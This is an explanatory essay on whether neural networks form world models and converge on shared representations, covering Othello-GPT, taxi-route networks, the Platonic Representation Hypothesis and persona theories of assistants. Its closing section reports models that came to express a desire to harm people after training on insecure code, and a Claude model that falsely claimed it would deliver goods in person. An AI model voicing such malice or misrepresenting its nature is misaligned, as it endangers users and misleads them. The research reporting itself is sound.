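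A simpler process from their work shows why such distinctions are worth keeping. It repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, and the predictor starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After "01", the next digit is the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the predictor can't tell which of those two digits was random. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the digit after "010" must be 0, and the digit after "100" must be 1. A predictor that had treated "01" and "10" as the same would have to guess.

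This argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which carry everything they retain in one internal state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, and Shai and colleagues present the extension to transformers as a hypothesis that their results support. For the process with 36 beliefs, they could recover the geometry only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. Good prediction also doesn't require beliefs to have a linear form, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without it. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the beliefs, so their experiments don't show that the network uses them to carry out Bayesian updates.

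### From small processes to ordinary text

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that belief updating should produce a geometry because two contexts with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions about the whole future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to several agents that exchange information, and shows that each agent's belief state is a component of the belief state of the whole system. This setting is closer to that of a model that acts on a computer and reads the results.

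The theory, however, describes an ideal predictor. As *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out, it doesn't specify whether or how a network will generalise to sequences it never saw in training. Two networks could make the same predictions on familiar sequences but different predictions on new ones.

Ordinary text raises two more problems. The experiments by Shai and colleagues used three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, but representing beliefs about the causes of human writing would take far more dimensions than a residual stream has. A language model would have to compress those beliefs, and nobody knows what information would be lost. Researchers also can't calculate the correct beliefs for comparison, because they don't know the hidden states behind a news article or a novel.

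*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for belief-like shapes in Gemma-2-9B, an openly available language model, without assuming what the hidden states were. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. It found 13 groups of directions whose joint activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. If a point in such a shape represents a mixture of possibilities, its position should predict the next token better than any single direction in the group.

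Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also stood out when Levinson steered the model by changing its activity. That group seemed to separate first-, second- and third-person text, but its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group. A second model, used to judge the text, could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the evidence from small processes.

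### Othello

Board games are a useful test case because researchers know the true state at every move and there are too many possible games for a model to memorise. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Predicting legal moves from a list of earlier moves therefore seems to require some record of the board.

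*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), the first study of Othello-GPT, trained one network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing. Both networks received only the names of the squares played, such as "A4". The top prediction of the network trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training set. The error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

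They then trained a small nonlinear probe to read the state of each square from the network's activity. It mislabelled 1.7% of squares in the network trained on random games and 26.2% in an untrained network, so most of its accuracy came from what the network had learned. Next they edited the activity until the probe's output showed a changed disc, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per board on average, against 2.68 without the edit. Edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, which would be surprising if the network had only memorised common positions.

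In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe can read the squares as "mine" and "yours" with 99.6% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction for a square to the residual stream changed the predicted moves about as effectively as the earlier method.

They also found a sign that the network didn't rely on its internal board alone. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty and a larger share of those are legal, so a simple rule about an empty square and its neighbours might be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed the moves in these positions, which suggests that the network combined the two methods.

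### A taxi network and its map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi journeys through Manhattan into lists of directions, each with a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southeast". They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks. None of the networks received a map of the city, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

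The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all their next moves followed a real street, and 97% of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the predictions were consistent with each other. Two partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The network trained on random walks failed this test about half the time, and the other two failed it at least 90% of the time.

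Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or crossed over others on non-existent flyovers. To test whether occasional mistakes by a network with an accurate map could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

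The most practical test forced the networks to take detours. When random legal moves replaced 10% of its chosen moves, the network trained on shortest routes completed 8% of its journeys correctly, down from 99%. The same test barely affected the network trained on random walks, but its success rate fell to 51% when the legal moves it rated least likely replaced three quarters of its chosen moves.

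### How local rules can predict well

A network might achieve this mixture of success and failure with many local rules, such as "after several moves north, north is usually possible" or "on the way to the station, turn east here". Each rule works on the journeys that produced it, but the rules need not be consistent with a single map. Two routes to the same corner could trigger different rules, and a detour could take the taxi to a place where none of the relevant rules works.

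Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example based on the game Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose the grid is 1,000 rows high and a program always gives each column a probability of one in seven. The program makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Two positions can allow the same next moves, with their legal moves differing only hundreds of moves later, so a test of single moves would hardly ever distinguish this program from one that counts the discs.

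A model that scores well on single steps can also fail often over a long sequence, because errors accumulate. If each move is legal 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 60% of 50-move journeys are legal throughout.

The same problem can affect language models that solve puzzles in words. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 statements about who sat where among three people. The model solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it treated them consistently in only 21% of cases. The result is a few years old, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a model can answer correctly and still judge equivalent situations inconsistently.

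### The map inside the random-walk network

A network can behave incoherently even when its internal map is coherent, because it can lose track of its position on the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network trained on random walks and found that this largely explained its incoherent behaviour.

They represented each intersection as a direction, calculated as the network's average activity there minus its average activity overall. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. They then tried to "teleport" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the direction for another. The network chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

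The network also represented the streets, which are the rules for moving from one position to the next. A linear probe given an intersection and a move identified the next intersection in 89% of cases, including at intersections Beckmann and colleagues had not used to train it. A separate "compass" represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal moves but seldom reached distant places.

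The failures came from how the network stores the map. It packs directions for thousands of intersections into a small part of the residual stream, so many of them overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a move that is legal only there. This happens mostly when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the situations in the map test.

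Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place. In every pair, the network's activity gave the correct shared intersection for both routes. Yet 94 pairs failed the consistency test because the continuations led into situations where the network later lost track of its position. When the researchers strengthened the network's representation of the correct position after each move, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position therefore explains much, but possibly not all, of the network's poor performance.

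The networks trained on shortest routes differ from the others. The table's first two columns of results come from the behavioural tests, and the last two come from the study of internal activity.

| Training journeys | Consistent after two routes to the same place (Vafa and colleagues) | Correct journeys with 10% random detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | Streets recovered (Beckmann and colleagues) |
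|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 5% | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99.6% | 89% |

The first two networks learned a sense of direction, so they did more than memorise routes. But they are better described as combining that sense with local rules than as having an accurate map.

A network may also learn local rules as a step toward learning a map. In one training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the network first grouped intersections that allowed the same moves and only later separated the intersections within each group. The finished map keeps much of this grouping, which makes the network more robust because a move chosen for the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too.

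Evidence from other domains is also mixed. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) mention a transformer that predicted planetary orbits without recovering Newton's laws. But in their own experiments, fairly small language models tracked objects through short stories as well as people do.

### When a coherent model is more likely

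The training data seems to matter most. In random walks and random Othello games, the next move is mostly unpredictable except that it must be legal, so a network can improve its predictions only by learning which moves are legal. The range of situations in the data also matters, for taxi routes as for Othello, because a shortest route never includes what happens after a wrong turn.

The random datasets were also much larger, which could explain part of their advantage. But the second taxi network was much larger than the first and was trained on more than ten times as many journeys (31 million against 2.9 million). Its map was no better overall, so more examples of the same narrow behaviour are evidently not enough.

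The effect of capacity is less straightforward. A network needs enough capacity to hold the relevant states and update them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. This makes sense if each layer can carry out another step of the update. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower network with the same number of layers handled detours better than the original, although its internal map was about equally good. A very large network might have room to memorise many special cases, and so have less need for a common map.

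Long-range dependence favours a coherent model because rules that look only at recent tokens can't exploit it. But training can miss a dependence that hardly improves predictions, as Vakalis found. In the example of Nadia's moods, a predictor that ignores past letters has an average loss of 1 bit per letter. Using the last letter lowers the loss to 0.94, and using the last two lowers it only to 0.92. A different training target can favour a coherent model more strongly. Beckmann and colleagues tested a network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. A probe recovered 95% of the streets from it, compared with 82% from a similar network trained only on the next move.

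Human writing resembles championship games more than random ones, because people write for a purpose and leave out most of what could happen. Its variety is an advantage, because the same facts about people and objects matter in novels, manuals and emails. Stories often depend on who saw what. If Nadia's laptop falls, whether she was in the room can affect a word several pages later. Tracking this would therefore help a language model predict text, but a local rule such as "people who have left the room don't know what happened there" would also work in most stories. The rule would fail if Nadia had watched the fall through a webcam, so a story like that would be a better test of whether the model tracks what she believes.

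## Do different networks arrive at the same representations, and why would they?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are coming to represent the world alike, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and modality (the kind of data, such as text or images). Their explanation is that different kinds of data depend on the same world. Photographs of dogs and sentences about dogs, for example, both depend on what dogs are like. They expect the networks' representations to become more similar as the networks become more capable, converging on a shared statistical model of the events that produce the data. The hypothesis is named after Plato, who compared ordinary perception to watching shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, text and images are the shadows, and the events are the objects that cast them.

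### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues argue that giving a network more tasks can only shrink the set of representations that work for all of them. Any representation good enough for a hundred tasks is also good enough for the first ten, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Cao and Yamins had already called this the contravariance principle: harder tasks have fewer solutions. Predicting text is very hard because the next word can depend on grammar, arithmetic or what a character believes.

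Larger networks should also be more likely to arrive at the same representation. Small networks may be unable to reach the best representation, and each may learn a different approximation, whereas large networks can all come close to it. Huh and colleagues expect large networks to fit the data simply, even though they could fit it in many needlessly complicated ways, because training favours simple fits. They suggest that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

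However, solutions can be few without being similar. The equation x² = 4 has only two solutions, 2 and −2, but they are much further apart than any two of the infinitely many numbers between 1.9 and 2.1.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle that concerns similarity. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match, apart from their order and scale. As in the example from Braun and colleagues, purely linear networks can be weakly but not strongly aligned, because a later layer can undo any invertible mixing of the units. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit, such as setting negative values to zero, and a later layer generally can't undo mixing that happened before this function was applied. If two networks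 are weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinear function, each unit that the task uses must therefore have a counterpart in the other network. When a layer has d units and the task requires at least m of them, at least m/d of the units match.

If a task needs 80 units, the theorem guarantees that 80% of the units will match in a layer of 100, but only 0.8% in a layer of 10,000. It is therefore informative only for networks with little spare capacity. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that larger networks converge because they have more capacity. Convergence in very large networks seems to depend mostly on the bias towards simple fits, and nobody has shown that this bias is strong enough to produce it.

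### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also propose what the shared representation might be. They imagine a world made of separate events and count how often each pair occurs close together in time. Their measure of association between events a and b is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If snow and gloves each appear in 10% of periods, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or about 1.4. The PMI of unrelated events is zero.

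In contrastive learning, a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, and under mild conditions, the best such network maps each observation x to a vector f(x) such that f(a)·f(b) equals the pointwise mutual information, PMI(a, b), plus a constant. Suppose every event has one photograph and one sentence. Pairs of photographs then co-occur as often as the matching pairs of sentences, so a vision network and a language network have the same PMI values to reproduce. Their vectors will encode the same similarities between events, up to a constant.

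The proof covers contrastive learners, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues cite related results for predictive training, but the argument is less well established there.

The one-to-one pairing is a more serious problem. A photograph of Nadia's laptop on the floor doesn't show whether she thinks her files are safe, and a sentence about her belief doesn't show how the screen cracked. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can't converge fully when their data contain different information, and suggest that the amount of information the data share would limit how far the networks agree. Images and text may share little information about beliefs, so comparing networks trained on them tells us little about whether networks would converge on a representation of minds.

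Colour is a more favourable case for independent convergence. Language models could have inherited their match with human colour perception from human writing, but Huh and colleagues derived roughly the same arrangement of colours without text, from how often colours occur together in a collection of small photographs. This evidence is limited, however, because people chose what to photograph, and cameras record colour in three channels designed to suit human eyes.

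### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, then checked whether both models placed the same items close together.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares each item's k nearest neighbours in the two models. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbours for item i, and there are n items, the score is

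(1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k.

It is 1 if the models share every neighbour and 0 if they share none. Here is an invented example with five captioned photographs and k = 2.

| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Car | lorry, dog | lorry, dog | 1 |
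| Lorry | car, wolf | car, dog | 0.5 |

The score is the average overlap, 0.8. Random neighbours would score k/(n − 1) = 0.5 on average, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The sample is also too small to be very informative. Both models place the dog near the car only because there is just one other vehicle.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed better on a range of visual tasks also had more similar representations. They then compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, measuring how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two models shared. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. In a further test, more detailed captions also increased this overlap.

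The highest score was only about 0.16, though, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

### Correcting scores for width and depth

Similarity scores can rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces this partly to width, the number of values in each vector. When the vectors are wide and researchers compare only a few items, some values in one network will match values in the other by chance. This particularly affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the full tables of similarities between items. Its chance score grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by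 the number of items. The chance score of the nearest-neighbour measure depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of items.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances for a high score by luck, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one. They then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many repetitions they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s becomes

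(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose two small networks score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and two large ones score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.13 and 0.14, so nearly all the apparent growth came from size.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 items. CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and at 0.45 afterwards. The calibrated CKA scores also showed no systematic increase with model size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the exact distances between them, so Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. A comparison of video and language models gave a similar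 result.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure, the nearest-neighbour score, with a global one, CKA. But CKA also depends on how similar items are, while the nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are related, so they had changed two things at once. The 2026 paper therefore uses a global measure that compares only which items are related. It connects each model's items in a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins them all with the least total length, and counts the links that two models have in common.

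After calibration, this score also rose with capability. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. The two scores agree partly by construction, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local.

You et al. then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well. When a 10% mismatch reduced a link's weight by about 60%, the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%. Stricter requirements also weakened the trend with capability at both scales. Both groups therefore find that networks' representations match much better on which items are related than on exact distances.

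Shuffling can show whether two representations are related, but not whether the relationship comes from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Networks with similar architectures can turn similar sentences into similar vectors before they have learned anything, and this similarity would still pass the shuffling test. A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing. The problem is smaller when one model receives images and the other receives text.

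### From a thousand items to millions

The vision-language comparisons above all used the same 1,024 items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the data a model receives as well as on the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept these items as queries but drew each model's neighbours from much larger collections.

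When the number of candidates grew from 1,024 to 15 million, agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. Both models may match a car to the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models fell much less over the same larger collections.

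A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which would give a score below 0.000001. Koepke and colleagues accept this but argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

The scores stayed stable when the neighbourhood size, k, was kept at 1% of the collection as it grew. Koepke and colleagues argue that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues reported was therefore agreement about broad categories, because their ten neighbours out of 1,024 were also about 1% of the items. In a collection of 15 million, the nearest 1% would be 150,000 items. The same objection applies to the spanning trees, which You and colleagues also built from 1,024 items.

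The trend with capability also depends on the level of detail. With a million candidates, more capable language models agreed better with vision models when k was 1% of the collection, but not when k was 10. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with newer models, 55 language models in all. The newer models didn't continue the upward trend when they measured capability by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when they used text prediction or common-sense sentence completion instead.

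Short captions might explain some of the disagreement, because they leave out most of what an image shows. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Gemini, a model that accepts images, write captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories. Agreement between vision and language models improved up to about 100 to 250 words and then levelled off. They compared this agreement with that between two vision models, a reasonable estimate of the highest achievable score. Vision-language agreement reached 83 to 92% of that level when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences, but only 51 to 58% when measured by the correlation between the two models' full sets of distances.

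These results are consistent with the finding that global convergence largely disappears after calibration. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement grows with capability, and two models can agree substantially about broad categories without agreeing more as they improve.

Agreement was much closer within a single modality. When Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models arranged the captions within each category, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. The models had similar architectures and had probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement could be due to these similarities as much as to anything about the images.

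### Translating between embedding spaces

Researchers can compute a similarity score only if they know which caption belongs to which image. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the geometry alone is enough to match two models. They studied text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector, called an embedding. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's embeddings into another's without training on any passage encoded by both.

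This is possible in principle if the vectors form a distinctive enough shape. If you had two unlabelled maps of the same towns, one of them rotated, you could match the dots by their pattern of clusters and gaps. You couldn't do this if the towns were spaced evenly around a circle, because many rotations would fit equally well.

For each encoder, vec2vec learns one small network that converts its vectors to a common format and another that converts them back. A classifier learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the classifier mistakes for genuine. This training alone could produce realistic vectors that belong to the wrong passages. Jha and colleagues therefore also require that translating a vector and then translating it back recovers the original, and that translation preserves the similarities between passages. When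 they removed either requirement in one test, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

They trained the translators on two separate sets of a million passages, then tested whether the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one. The table also gives the correct vector's average rank, which would be about 4,096 if the order were random.

| Translation | Test passages | Correct match | Average rank |
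|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Web questions and answers | 99% | 1.2 |
| E5 to GTR | Web questions and answers | 82% | 2.6 |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 60% | 23 |
| E5 to GTR | Medical records | 1% | 1,030 |
| CLIP to Granite | Web questions and answers | 72% | 4.5 |
| GTE to CLIP | Web questions and answers | 0% | 3,233 |

The good results are stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score for the same encoders would be, because a match this accurate requires the two sets of vectors to share enough detail to identify individual passages. The translations also preserved content. Jha and colleagues reconstructed text from translated vectors of company emails, and for some pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed information from as many as 80% of the emails.

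The method was much less reliable on medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, and for CLIP, which was trained partly on images. It also needs a lot of data. In one test, it matched 81% of passages correctly with 50,000 vectors from the source encoder, but only 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns the spaces with linear transformations, a simpler kind of map.

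Jha and colleagues call their claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but it is narrower than the original because it covers only networks with the same objective and modality. Text encoders learn to place passages with similar meanings close together, and most of those studied were variants of a few related architectures. Their agreement makes it very likely that different networks can extract the same structure from text. It doesn't show that a network trained on something else would find that structure, or that the networks compute it in the same way.

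### Where the shared structure comes from

Some of the geometry follows directly from patterns in language. For example, language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how often pairs of months occur together in text. That frequency depends only on the interval between the months, so January and March have about the same association as April and June. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount doesn't change their association.

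A 12 × 12 table whose entries depend only on the interval between months around the year can be broken down into waves. The slowest pair are cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), where m is the number of the month. A word-embedding model with limited dimensions keeps the strongest components. If association falls off smoothly with the interval, these are usually the slowest waves, so month m lies at the point (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)) on a circle. Karkada and colleagues give related explanations for why years form a smooth curve and why a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities.

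Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together from the training text, and the circle still appeared in models with a moderate number of dimensions. They prove that this robustness arises when a hidden variable controls how often words occur together. For months, that variable could be the time of year. January and February would both still occur with words like "snow" and "heating", even if no sentence mentioned both months.

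Two language models could therefore share this geometry simply because they learned from text with the same statistics. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, makes this point about the Platonic hypothesis in general. It accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics, but argues that the mathematics only compares relations between items. The proof by Huh and colleagues ends with a table of co-occurrences, and the claim that this table reflects an ideal reality goes beyond the proof. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper suggests that human practices connect vision and language, within limits set by the physical world. The shared geometry would then change as practices change. For example, text from 1980 would probably place "phone" nearer to "cord" than to "camera".

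"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" by Huh and colleagues assumes less about reality in its proof than its name suggests. An "event" in the proof can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Their broader argument does assume a common world behind images and text, which is a reasonable explanation for why the two agree at all. But that assumption needs its own argument, because the same co-occurrences could have arisen in other ways.

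Even a perfect match between two networks wouldn't show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies an old philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem, to the hypothesis. Suppose a pattern of activity appears for cats and also for foxes at dusk. It might represent "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "cat or fox at dusk" and always be right. If a second network has the same pattern in the same situations, the similarity score is perfect, but we can't use it to determine which description is correct. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses the pattern in its tasks.

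The data also limit what networks could converge on. According to *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, an online essay, networks are converging on "the statistical signature of the human-scale world", which is the part of reality that people photograph and write about. That part includes both physical facts and human conventions. The circle of months partly reflects the Earth's orbit, but people decided to divide the year into twelve. The seven-day week is not based on an astronomical cycle, but its days repeat in a fixed order, so the same mathematics would predict a circle for them too. If every language model arranged the days in the same circle, they would all have correctly learned a human custom.

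## Would predicting people make a model work like a person?

A language model can learn facts from text, such as that a week has seven days, without learning how people think. But people produce text by thinking, so a model that gets good at predicting text might also acquire some of the thought processes that produced it. The model would then resemble people in its algorithm as well as in what it knows.

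### Pretraining as distillation

One argument that predicting people would make a model work like a person is based on distillation, in which developers train one network (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can learn to behave much like the teacher even if nobody can see how the teacher works inside. According to this argument, pretraining is distillation with people as the teachers, and it produces a partial copy of human minds.

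The training loss supports the comparison. If P gives the probabilities of what people write next in some context, and Q gives the model's predictions, the average loss is

H(P) + Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Training can't change H(P), the entropy of what people write. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if Q equals P. So a model can lower its loss only by bringing its predictions closer to what people write. Distillation lowers the same kind of divergence, with a teacher network's probabilities in place of P.

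Supporters add that a cybernetic view of minds, as general learning systems shaped mostly by their data, predicted in advance that language models would have human quirks such as susceptibility to flattery and difficulty multiplying numbers. The arithmetic difficulty is weak evidence, because any system that has to answer in a few steps would struggle with long multiplication. Susceptibility to flattery is stronger evidence, but developers also post-train models on human ratings, and it may come from raters preferring agreeable replies.

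The analogy is also weaker than the formula suggests, because P describes what people write and not how they come to write it. Suppose a repair shop erases the disk in Nadia's laptop, and she writes the shop an angry letter. While writing, she may delete three opening sentences, remember an earlier argument and decide against making a threat. None of this appears in the letter, and many different processes could have produced the same text. A student network can also be trained on its teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, whereas a language model in pretraining is trained only on the word Nadia chose.

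People sometimes write down their intermediate steps, as in worked solutions to maths problems. A model can learn those steps, and when it writes them out before answering, they lead to correct answers for the same reason they do for people. The distillation argument is therefore most convincing for thinking that people write down.

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that less visible features of thought would transfer poorly. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teachers to favour a particular animal and had them generate sequences of numbers. They then trained students on the numbers and measured how much more likely the students became to name that animal.

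| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang and colleagues' results show that transfer can happen without shared starting weights, but is usually much weaker. A brain and a transformer have far less in common than two transformers do, so a model probably inherits little from people beyond what it can learn from the content and statistics of their writing.

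### What language carries

That content may still include a lot about how people think. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) describes language as a compressed product of many minds. A vocabulary preserves distinctions that people have found useful over generations. Few of us could invent number words, but we learn them easily. People who never learn any struggle to represent exact quantities, even if everyone around them counts. A model that has to predict text on subjects as varied as recipes and feelings can learn such distinctions without having to invent them.

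Lupyan and colleagues argue that people depend on language in a similar way. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. Adults who lose language after a stroke don't have pronounced difficulties with theory of mind, which suggests that people need language more for learning about minds than for reasoning about them later. Lupyan and colleagues predict that AI systems trained without language would struggle with theory of mind too.

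If they are right, people and models learn many of their concepts of the mind from the same source. That is a good reason to expect the concepts to have the same content, but a weaker reason to expect the same algorithm, because two learners can learn the concept of resentment from the same novels and still apply it through different steps.

### Simulators and personas

A model that can predict many writers can also write as any of them. It chooses a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats, so it could write Nadia's whole letter and then the shop's reply. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes an older view of language models as simulators of many characters, which the pseudonymous writer janus and others began setting out in 2022. On this view, the network is distinct from the characters it simulates, so neither Nadia's fury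 nor the shop manager's calm describes the network.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, extend this view to AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate personas based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. Post-training then "elicits and refines" one persona, the Assistant, and users interact with something like a character in a story. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, but are more cautious about attributing them to the network that simulates it.

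Their account explains a surprising result about training. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also started to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would write such code. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1% of plausible assistants are malicious, and that a malicious one puts a security flaw in half its programs, compared with 1% for a helpful one. After a single flawed program, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice to

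0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34.

If the user had asked for a flawed program, and both kinds of assistant would have written one, the probability would have stayed at 1%. This fits the experiments, in which models trained on the same insecure code didn't become broadly malicious when the training prompts had asked for it. However, Marks and colleagues think that treating all such training as Bayesian updating about a character would go too far.

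Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Saying this would not have helped it run the business, so the model probably learned to do it from text about people.

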